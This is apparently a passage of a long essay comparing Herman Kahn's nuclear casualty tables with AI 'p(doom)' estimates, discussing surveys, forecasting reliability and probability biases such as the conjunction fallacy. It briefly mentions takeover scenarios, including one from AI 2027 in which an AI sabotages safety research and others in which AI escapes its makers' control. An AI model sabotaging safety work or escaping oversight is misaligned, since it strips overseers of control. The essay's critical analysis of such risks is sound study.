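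Critics of the nuclear strategists had raised the same suspicion, that alarming studies served the budgets of the Air Force and the civil defence office. President Eisenhower gave a famous version of it in January 1961, when he warned of the influence of a "military-industrial complex" and said that public policy might become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". Strategies that aimed at Soviet missile bases suited the Air Force, RAND's main client, because they required large numbers of accurate weapons that the Navy's submarines could not then supply. Fear of a missile gap that proved imaginary also favoured Air Force spending.

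While Herman Kahn worked at RAND, his support for shelters went against the Air Force's interests. After he left, the same opinion brought in income through the Hudson Institute's paid research for the federal civil defence office. The change of client made his argument for shelters no better or worse. The most damaging criticism of the strategists' calculations came from Rudolf Peierls and P. M. S. Blackett, who examined the assumptions and did not need to know who had paid for the work.

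## Putting numbers on mass death, from Kahn's tables to p(doom)

Rudolf Peierls and P. M. S. Blackett could examine the strategists' assumptions partly because the strategists had turned them into figures. Herman Kahn's most notorious figures are in a short table in *On Thermonuclear War*, under the title "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States". Each row pairs a number of American dead with the time the economy would need to recover:

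| Dead | Economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 1 year |
| 5,000,000 | 2 years |
| 10,000,000 | 5 years |
| 20,000,000 | 10 years |
| 40,000,000 | 20 years |
| 80,000,000 | 50 years |
| 160,000,000 | 100 years |

The United States had about 180 million people in 1960, so about one in nine people would survive in the last row. Kahn printed the question "Will the survivors envy the dead?" below the figures.

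Kahn's recovery times allow about half a year for each million dead, and slightly more in the last two rows. A real economy would hardly recover so regularly, since a country that lost its oil refineries might recover slowly even if few people had died. Kahn was probably rounding off a general judgement rather than reporting seven separate calculations. He had worked on a RAND study of whether the small towns and countryside could rebuild the largest cities, and he thought they could do it in about ten years if the government prepared.

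### Why Kahn counted

Kahn's main reason for estimating deaths was practical. If a country could have held the deaths in a war to forty million but neglected its preparations and lost eighty million, he wrote, the neglect would have caused an additional disaster almost as bad as the original one. He thought it well worth spending a few billion dollars to cut forty million deaths to twenty million, though he granted that the survivors would not dance in the streets over losing only twenty million. People who say that any nuclear war would be the end of everything cannot express the difference between these outcomes.

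Kahn also used figures to compare war with the harms people accept in peacetime. About 4 per cent of children were already born with serious defects, and he thought fallout from a war might add another 1 per cent. He suggested that American leaders might accept that risk if the alternative was to give up Europe to the Soviet Union.

Kahn asked Americans how many American deaths would be too many for the United States to keep its promise to defend Europe. At first most told him that no threat would stop their country from keeping its word. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, their answers generally fell between ten and sixty million. Kahn reasoned that if Soviet retaliation would kill more than that, the Soviets had no cause to believe the promise.

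The word "megadeath", meaning one million deaths, does not appear in *On Thermonuclear War*, though many people think Kahn counted in megadeaths. Dictionaries trace it to 1953, seven years before the book. Marcus Raskin, a former member of Kennedy's National Security Council staff, helped attach it to nuclear strategists with a 1963 article called "The Megadeath Intellectuals". In 1982 Kahn said that he knew of no analyst who used the term, and added, "The peace people use it and they think we use it." He had an obvious reason to deny it, and could speak only for the analysts he knew. The word imitates "megaton", which planners did use, so either a planner or a critic could have coined it as a joke. Kahn wrote out the millions of dead in full numerals, which offended readers even without the word.

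### Taboo trade-offs

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Philip Tetlock offered an explanation for this kind of anger in *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997). People follow different rules in different relationships. Family members share, soldiers obey rank, friends take turns, and shoppers pay prices. Fiske and Tetlock argued that people feel outrage when somebody applies prices to a relationship that follows another rule, for instance by offering to buy a friend's child.

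Tetlock and his colleagues tested the idea in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), whose title recalls Kahn's. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay a million dollars for a transplant to save a five-year-old boy, or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him for choosing the hospital. Even when he saved the boy, they thought worse of him if he had deliberated for a long time than if he had decided at once. Other participants read that he had to choose between two dying boys, which the researchers called a tragic trade-off because both sides were sacred. These participants thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time.

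Everybody prefers twenty million deaths to forty million, so Kahn's comparison of the two involves no trade-off. But his table lists deaths beside economic output, and his remark about defective births weighed children against territory. He could have answered that "Europe" meant the freedom of several hundred million people, which would make the choice tragic rather than taboo. The result about long thought may also help explain why readers resented a book of more than 650 pages. It doesn't show that they were right, since a hospital that refused to compare costs would save fewer patients.

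### Two meanings of numbness

William Lee Miller and Carol Cohn worried that calm talk about mass death weakens feeling. Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist, interviewed about 75 survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in 1962 and described them in *Death in Life* (1968). Many told him that they had stopped feeling anything soon after the explosion, although they knew that people were dying around them. He called this psychic numbing and thought it protected survivors from horror that would otherwise have overwhelmed them. Lifton later applied the term more loosely to weapon designers, planners and the general public, although planners had not witnessed any horror they needed protection from.

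The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the same phrase for people's failure to feel more as the number of victims grows. In a 2007 experiment with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, participants received five dollars and could give some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. People who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and people who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut donations by about 40 per cent. The result is now in some doubt, because Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment online with about a thousand people and found no advantage for the single child.

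If Slovic is right, Kahn has a good defence. Most readers feel much the same about forty million deaths as about eighty million, so they need arithmetic to see that the difference matters. Slovic concluded that people can't rely on feeling to respond properly to genocide, and need laws and deliberate reasoning as well. But figures that don't move people are also unlikely to make them demand shelters. And some readers were plainly not numb, such as James Newman, who was furious with Kahn and called the book a tract on mass murder.

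### "Mathematical certainty"

The figure people quote about AI is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Kahn's table gives the harm a war would do but not the chance of war, while p(doom) gives the chance of one outcome and omits everything milder. Multiplying a p(doom) of 10 per cent by the world's 8.3 billion people gives 830 million expected deaths, but nobody who quotes the figure expects a disaster of that size. Each row of Kahn's table, by contrast, describes a war that a government could prepare for.

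The closest nuclear equivalent of p(doom) came from C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled a warning Snow gave on the front page of the *New York Times* in 1960. Snow said that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their weapons. Schelling added that nobody seemed to find this extravagant.

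Snow's claim was a little more modest in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, an address to American scientists that was probably the source of the newspaper story. He predicted that without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, "some of those bombs are going off" within ten years at most, through accident, folly or madness. A single accidental explosion would have fulfilled that prediction. He still called it a certainty and told scientists they had a duty to explain it.

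In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. But the arms race went on, and the world's stockpile reached 70,000 weapons in 1986, according to Wang's *The Logic of Nuclear Exchange and the Refinement of American Deterrence Strategy*. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. The ordinary explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

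Schelling could not say whether the long peace was an achievement or "stunning good fortune". A calculation helps a little. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10 per cent a year, the world would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding one between 1960 and his lecture in 2005. At 1 per cent a year, it would have had about a 64 per cent chance. The peace is therefore strong evidence against Snow's certainty and against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, but very weak evidence against a yearly risk of 1 per cent, which few people would call safe.

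### From a joke to a survey question

P(doom) began as half-joking shorthand among AI researchers and LessWrong readers. Journalists took it up after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the most prominent warning of that year, contained no number. It was a single sentence, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several AI companies, that called for making the risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

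The figures in the news come mostly from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers four times since 2016. It asked them how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or cause "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the latest survey, gives a median of 10 per cent.

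The median doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Most people answer such questions with round numbers like 1, 5 or 10, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 per cent. If about fifteen of those respondents had answered below 10 per cent, the median would also have been below 10.

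The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a public Harvard event, surveyed beforehand for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), gave much higher figures than AI researchers had. So did 59 attendees of a 2026 meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk.

| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
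| Attendees of the existential-risk meeting | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |

The questions differed slightly, but the gap is probably mostly because worried people go to events about AI risk. The AI Impacts sample has the opposite problem. Only about 10 per cent of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and the sample probably included too few people from the leading companies, who now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

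"Doom" is also hard to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "extinction" strictly, to mean that no human being remains alive. A disaster that killed billions would not qualify unless some further process killed the survivors, and neither would any row of Kahn's table. The AI Impacts question is much broader. It also covers a future in which everyone lives comfortably but permanently under the control of machines, so someone who expected that future might give the same answer as someone who expected a plague.

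*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models from 33 developers for their estimates in November 2026. The median was 10 per cent, double the figure that researchers had given in 2023, and more reasoning barely changed it. The models had learned from text in which people constantly quote researchers' estimates, so their answers are hardly independent of those estimates.

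### Whether the odds mean anything

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against using these figures. Like Anatol Rapoport writing about the nuclear planners, they pointed out that there are no past cases to calculate from, since humans have never built a superintelligence. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit and the laws of physics to calculate the chance that it will hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the estimates rest only on personal judgement, and that writing them as percentages makes them look like measurements.

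Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that good forecasters could make up for the lack of data, because a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with very rare events. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Suppose a forecaster gives 1 per cent to a disaster whose real chance is one in ten thousand. If the disaster doesn't happen, the exaggeration worsens the score by about 0.0001. Giving 60 per cent instead of 70 to an election result that comes true worsens it by 0.07, or 700 times as much, so a forecaster could exaggerate the chance of every remote disaster a hundredfold and still win the tournament.

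Time will not settle the matter either. A reader might think the chance of extinction within ten years is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent. After ten safe years, that reader should still give the higher figure a 48 per cent chance of having been right. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to check. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected for this reason in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

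Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a stranger's hunch is not such a reason. They preferred policies that would make sense whether the risk was large or tiny.

People who defend the figures reply that those who refuse to give one are still making a judgement. Scott Alexander argued in 2024 that a probability is a clearer way to say how strongly you believe something. Mother Jones quoted Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that AI would cause a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. Readers can't tell whether he meant 5 per cent or 40. Governments also act on one-off judgements of this kind. President Obama's advisers gave him very different odds that Osama bin Laden was in the house that American forces raided in 2011, and he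 had to decide anyway. The raid showed within an hour who had been right, whereas a p(doom) can't be checked so quickly.

Another reply is that the exact figure doesn't matter. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania pointed out that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more, and concluded that the field "can't agree on anything". One of his readers answered that a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 17 per cent chance call for very similar policies. That is persuasive within that range, but less so against someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, which no survey can rule out. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. AI specialists put it at 3 per cent,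 and months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

Another reader of Hanania's noticed that some optimists may be counting on governments to step in. If so, their low figures are not a reason for governments to do nothing.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate how sound its methods were. A careful survey can show that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, which matters when critics dismiss it as a fringe belief, but it can't show that the researchers are right. Their answers to another question in the latest edition are a reason for caution. They gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Grace and her colleagues could not fully explain the 56-year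 gap.

Forecasters can do better when the event is less extreme and the question has a date. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. People will be able to check these forecasts, and similar ones with nearer dates, while there is still time to learn from them. Researchers can also say what they want done without agreeing on the odds. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

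### September 2026

Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On Tuesday 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of what he wrote. He accused both companies of racing towards an AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability.

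Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also reported that he admitted Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

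Hubinger soon added that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he feared a superintelligence created by AI improving itself. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, but its August risk assessment had also called the danger from its models low, though with less confidence than before. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees at Anthropic tended to be more worried.

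On 9 September Hinton told Victoria Derbyshire on the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Ball reports that she could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." He thought that she and other journalists should have asked where the number came from. Hinton knows a great deal about neural networks, but he offered no calculation to support it. A day later *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, said she was shocked, but suspected that some of the messages were marketing.

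According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", because current models weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

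Such conditions were easily lost when others repeated the figure. Hubinger had spoken of the next ten years, to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave more than 10 per cent for "this decade", which would usually mean by 2030, although the article itself quoted him correctly.

Other insiders gave estimates that aren't comparable. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss but set no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects both estimates with Hubinger's and notes these differences. Williams's figure could be consistent with Hubinger's if Hubinger expects governments to act.

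### Quoting the odds and carrying on

Critics in 1961 called Kahn callous for counting the dead, but few people blamed Hubinger for giving a number. The complaint in 2026 was that people who believed such numbers went on building AI. Coxon expected readers to ask why. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the stakes, and that people at Anthropic understood them but thought they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

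The charge is harder to answer than the one against Kahn. He had done some calculations for the hydrogen bomb early in his career, but by 1960 he was writing about weapons that governments already had. The AI companies are trying to build what their own staff fear. The charge also fits Coxon, who spent three years making the models more capable, better than it fits Hubinger, who works on reducing the risk.

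Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, a figure he calls absurdly high. He says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of interviews with insiders. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told the interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

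In Tetlock's terms, critics see a taboo trade-off between everyone's lives and profit or scientific glory. Anthropic's defenders see a tragic one, between a dangerous race with a careful company in it and a more dangerous race without one. Their case depends on how much Anthropic changes the risk, not on the total risk reported in headlines. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent if Anthropic carries on, and would be 12 per cent if it stopped. Then its work lowers the risk by two percentage points, and the 10 per cent is no reason for it to stop. But if its presence pushes rivals to move faster, the chance without it might be 8 per cent, and Anthropic would be adding to the danger despite its good intentions. Hubinger, Irving and Williams each gave a chance of extinction, but none of those figures shows how much their own companies raise or lower it.

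Irving thought the companies relied too heavily on the argument about competition. He told Reuters that they overestimated how far the problem was purely one of coordination, and that they could stop on their own. Coxon's objection was partly about authority. He wrote that nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack", its workplace chat program. That objection would hold even if Anthropic's participation did reduce the risk, because the people whose lives are at stake have not agreed to let the company decide.

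## Whether detail makes unlikely events seem likely

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent covers every way AI might kill everyone within ten years. The race ending of *AI 2027* describes only one, with a committee vote, a treaty and a dozen biological weapons, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. By the conjunction rule, several events happening together cannot be more probable than any one of them, whether or not they affect one another.

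Writers usually make a scenario more detailed by adding steps, and every uncertain step lowers the probability of the whole. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, the chance that events match the story is 64 per cent after two steps and about 33 per cent after all five. A reader who considers the steps one at a time will find each of them likely, and can end up believing a story that is probably false.

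### One path and many paths

People also make the opposite mistake of concluding that an outcome is unlikely because one story leading to it is unlikely. If a disaster could come about in twenty independent ways, each with a 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 64 per cent. Proving that one of the twenty was impossible would lower the total only to 62 per cent.

Gary Marcus's estimate of about four in a hundred billion for the *AI 2027* scenario is compatible with almost any view of the danger, because the probability of one path to an outcome is only a minimum for the probability of the outcome. Somebody who gives the scenario's race ending, in which humanity goes extinct, a 2 per cent chance must give extinction at least 2 per cent, and may give it far more. *Time* magazine's attack on *Fail-Safe* was limited in the same way, because it addressed the novel's plot but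 not the other ways an accident could begin, such as the false alarm of 1980.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument depends on there being many paths to catastrophe. In their chess example, a spectator expects the stronger program to win because it can win in countless ways. For the same reason, refuting their story of Sable would do little to weaken their argument.

Adding up the chances of separate routes to disaster can overstate the risk, because the routes may share a step. If all twenty routes require an AI that escapes its makers' control, and the chance of that is 10 per cent, the total cannot exceed 10 per cent however many routes a writer thinks of. If the chance of disaster after an escape is the same 64 per cent, the total is about 6 per cent. An argument against a shared step therefore lowers the total far more than an argument against the drones at the end. For example,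 if Maarten Boudry is right to doubt that language models have lasting goals, most stories of an AI takeover fail at once. Jan Kulveit's account of gradual disempowerment would still stand, because it does not require any machine to have goals.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether professional forecasters respect the conjunction rule. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union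 would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend relations. Poland was then under martial law, so an invasion was easy to picture.

The forecasters answered on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more. They also answered a question about American oil consumption, and that April 245 Canadian students had answered a similar one about a flood. The averages below are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very high answers.

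| Outcome | Judged probability alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet relations suspended (cause: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30 per cent fall in US oil consumption (cause: dramatic price rise) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowning over 1,000 people in North America (cause: Californian earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Adding a cause should not have raised any of the estimates, but it raised all three. The forecasters judged an invasion together with a break in relations to be more than three times as likely as a break in relations alone.

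Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Part of the gap also has an innocent explanation. A forecaster who had not connected Poland with a break in relations learned something useful from the question, and could reasonably have raised their estimate of a break from any cause. In that case, the first group had underestimated the risk because they had not thought of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman allowed for this, writing that people may overestimate events that fit a familiar picture, underestimate those that don't, or do both. Neither event happened in 1983, but that doesn't show which group was closer, because that outcome was very likely whether the true chance was 0.14 per cent or 0.47 per cent.

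The effect depends heavily on the causal link between the events. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, and 58 per cent of the students thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question was instead whether Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, the share making the mistake fell to 29 per cent. In another problem, students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into a smuggler. When no motive was given, 23 per cent thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the killing was said to be to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 per cent did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive had the most effect when it was believable and had not already occurred to the reader.

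*AI 2027* supplies such motives throughout. Few readers would have thought of an AI sabotaging safety research because it finds company rules annoying, and the comparison with an ambitious chief executive makes the idea easy to believe. Readers may learn something true from the motive about how such a system could behave, but it also makes the particular chain of events feel more likely.

### Plans that have to go right

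Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible or set bounds on its probability. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because this favours outcomes that a sequence of likely steps would produce, such as the success of a plan. The plan's failure may be just as probable, but it can happen in many ways that each look unlikely, and no single scenario covers them all.

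Detail can make an unlikely outcome seem likely, and this is a better criticism of Herman Kahn's chapters on recovery than the charge that he was heartless. Suppose a country can rebuild after a nuclear war only if ten conditions hold, among them that the government survives, the shelters work and farmers can get fuel. If each has a 95 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the plan has a 60 per cent chance of success. A reader who checks the conditions one by one will find each one plausible and will probably overlook the 40 per cent chance of failure. Rudolf Peierls's objection to Kahn's separate calculations went further, because one kind of damage can make the other conditions less likely to hold.

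Kahn's account of how a war might start is less open to the objection that detail makes unlikely events seem likely, because he described several ways and did not ask readers to believe in any particular one. Like his recovery plan, the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is more open to it, because the engineers' rescue works only if every step succeeds.

### Gigerenzer's objection

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer doubted that such experiments showed errors. He argued, in a chapter of Wright and Ayton's *Subjective probability* (1994) and elsewhere, that psychologists should distinguish the frequency of an event from the probability of a single case. A doctor can count how many men in a hundred have had heart attacks, but relations between two countries in 1983 will either break or not. On some theories of probability, a number attached to that single event has no definite meaning, so the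 forecasters broke no rule. He and his colleague Ralph Hertwig also thought that people often take "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "supported by what you have told me".

Much of the dispute concerned a fictional woman called Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This was not a mistake if they were judging which description suited her better.

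The rule does not depend on a record of past cases, because any future that contains both an invasion and a break contains a break. The objection about language is stronger, but Tversky and Kahneman also found the error in tests that did not use the word "probable". In one test, participants chose which sequence of die rolls to bet on, and most preferred a longer sequence to a shorter one contained within it, although any rolls that produced the longer sequence would also have produced the shorter.

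Both sides agree that the wording of a question matters a great deal. When students estimated percentages for a sample of Canadian men, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman asked other students how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent made the mistake. When they also asked how many of the men were over 55, the share fell to 11 per cent. Kahneman and Hertwig later tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001). Some wordings still produced the error when participants judged frequencies, so counting helps but does not always eliminate it.

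A scenario's writers could use this remedy by asking readers to imagine 100 futures that all begin on the day of publication. Readers would estimate in how many of them an AI outperforms the best programmers by the date in the story, and in how many of those the rest of the story also happens. The counts would still be guesses, because people cannot observe 100 futures as they can 100 patients. But a reader who had just written down 20 for the first event would find it hard to write 30 for the whole story.

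### Imagining a president

Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll attributed the result to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

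In his second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its wins and losses did not differ. In both experiments, students who also had to explain the imagined event gave much the same predictions as those who only imagined it.

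That last finding seems to conflict with the murder and heart attack problems, where the causal link accounted for much of the effect. Students who picture a candidate winning may think of reasons unprompted, which would explain why the instruction added nothing. Carroll's comparison doesn't show how far each group moved, since imagining a Carter win could have raised estimates of his chances in one group, or imagining a Ford win could have lowered them in the other. A presidential election with two leading candidates is also a poor stand-in for extinction, because the students already knew what a victory looked like and half of them were imagining something that was going to happen.

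A number printed beside a story can also influence a reader's estimate. People who have just considered a number tend to give answers closer to it, even when they have no reason to think it relevant, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The review *Anchoring effect* cites a 1989 study by Scott Plous that found this in estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war. A reader who sees Hubinger's 10 per cent before forming an opinion may therefore give a higher estimate than one who first sees the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

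### Listing the ways it could happen

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a more general account of these effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the basic formula, in which *s* stands for the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind:

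P(*A* rather than *B*) = *s*(*A*) ÷ (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

Suppose an AI takeover has a support of 2 and "anything else" has a support of 6. The judged probability of a takeover is then 2 ÷ 8, or 25 per cent. Replacing "anything else" with a list, such as AI progress stalling, governments imposing a halt, and engineers building systems that people can trust, may bring more evidence to mind. If that raises the support for the alternatives to 10, the probability of a takeover falls to about 17 per cent, although nobody has learned a new fact. Listing several ways a takeover could happen would raise the probability. Psychologists call this unpacking, and it works by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked or by making them pay more attention to those they knew.

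Doctors also tend to give possibilities more weight when they are named. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 per cent on average. The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. Their estimates for those three and "none of the above" added up to 69 per cent, and their average for gastroenteritis was 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the first group. The added detail probably improved the doctors' judgment, because appendicitis is a textbook cause of such pain and some of those with the short list seem to have neglected it.

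In a second experiment, detail took the doctors past the truth. Fifty-two physicians in Tel Aviv read about a retired farmer with a heart attack, and each judged one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Only one of these outcomes can happen, but the averages add up to 164 per cent. Every group also gave its outcome a higher probability than the rate in the medical literature. When Redelmeier and colleagues divided the future into just two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, medical students' averages added up to 99 per cent. So the doctors were giving too little weight to alternatives that nobody had spelled out, rather than just inflating whatever they were asked about.

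Surveys about AI could check for this by asking separate groups of respondents how likely several mutually exclusive futures are. If the average answers added up to 164 per cent, researchers would know that respondents had neglected the alternatives. Researchers who ask only for the chance of extinction cannot tell whether the answers are inflated.

New evidence can make the problem worse. Koehler and colleagues told 115 people at Stanford about a course a student had taken and asked how likely it was that the student was majoring in each of four social sciences. Only seven gave probabilities that totalled 100 per cent or less, and the totals were higher when the course was typical of all four subjects. News about AI often fits several stories equally well. The attack on Hugging Face fits both an account of machines slipping out of control and one of careless companies, so each side could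 reasonably see it as support for its own story but forget that it also supports the other's.

### When an example backfires

Listing examples of an event does not always make people judge it more likely. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky reported in 1997 that people judged death from homicide more likely when the question said "by an acquaintance or by a stranger". But in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (2001), Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski pointed out that Rottenstreich and Tversky had predicted such an effect three times and found it twice. Hadjichristidis and his colleagues questioned 162 British and American students. One question described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loved her stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hated some types of pet. Some students read "tarantulas or some other types of pets" and others read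 "horses or some other types of pets".

Naming a likely example such as tarantulas made almost no difference across the set of questions. Naming an unlikely one such as horses lowered the average estimate from 56.2 to 44.6 per cent, even though the question still covered every pet. This evidence comes from only seven questions, and most of the judgments were about how well an example fitted a description. By contrast, *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) describes the usual upward effect of unpacking, or naming specific examples, as robust, and found that it raised people's estimates of the CO2 emissions from travel. Both findings can be right, since a list of emissions reminds people of real quantities that add up, while a strange example may change what they think the question is about.

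If the downward effect extends to AI, the paperclip maximizer may have made the general danger seem less likely to people who heard that example first. Like the horse, the maximizer is an example that hardly anybody expects. Stephen Casper's worries about people gradually losing influence would be closer to the tarantula, though Hadjichristidis and colleagues' results suggest that even a good example may do little more than avoid making the danger seem less likely.

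### Giving every future the same amount of detail

Redelmeier and colleagues advised doctors to break up broad categories and to compare possibilities described at similar levels of detail. *AI 2027* follows this advice only in part. Both its endings result from the same rapid progress, so it gives no detailed account of a future in which progress stalls or a law stops OpenBrain in 2026. Those futures remain in "anything else", where readers are likely to give them too little weight. The Centre for Future Generations wrote a fairer set of five futures, including a new slump in AI, although they are much shorter.

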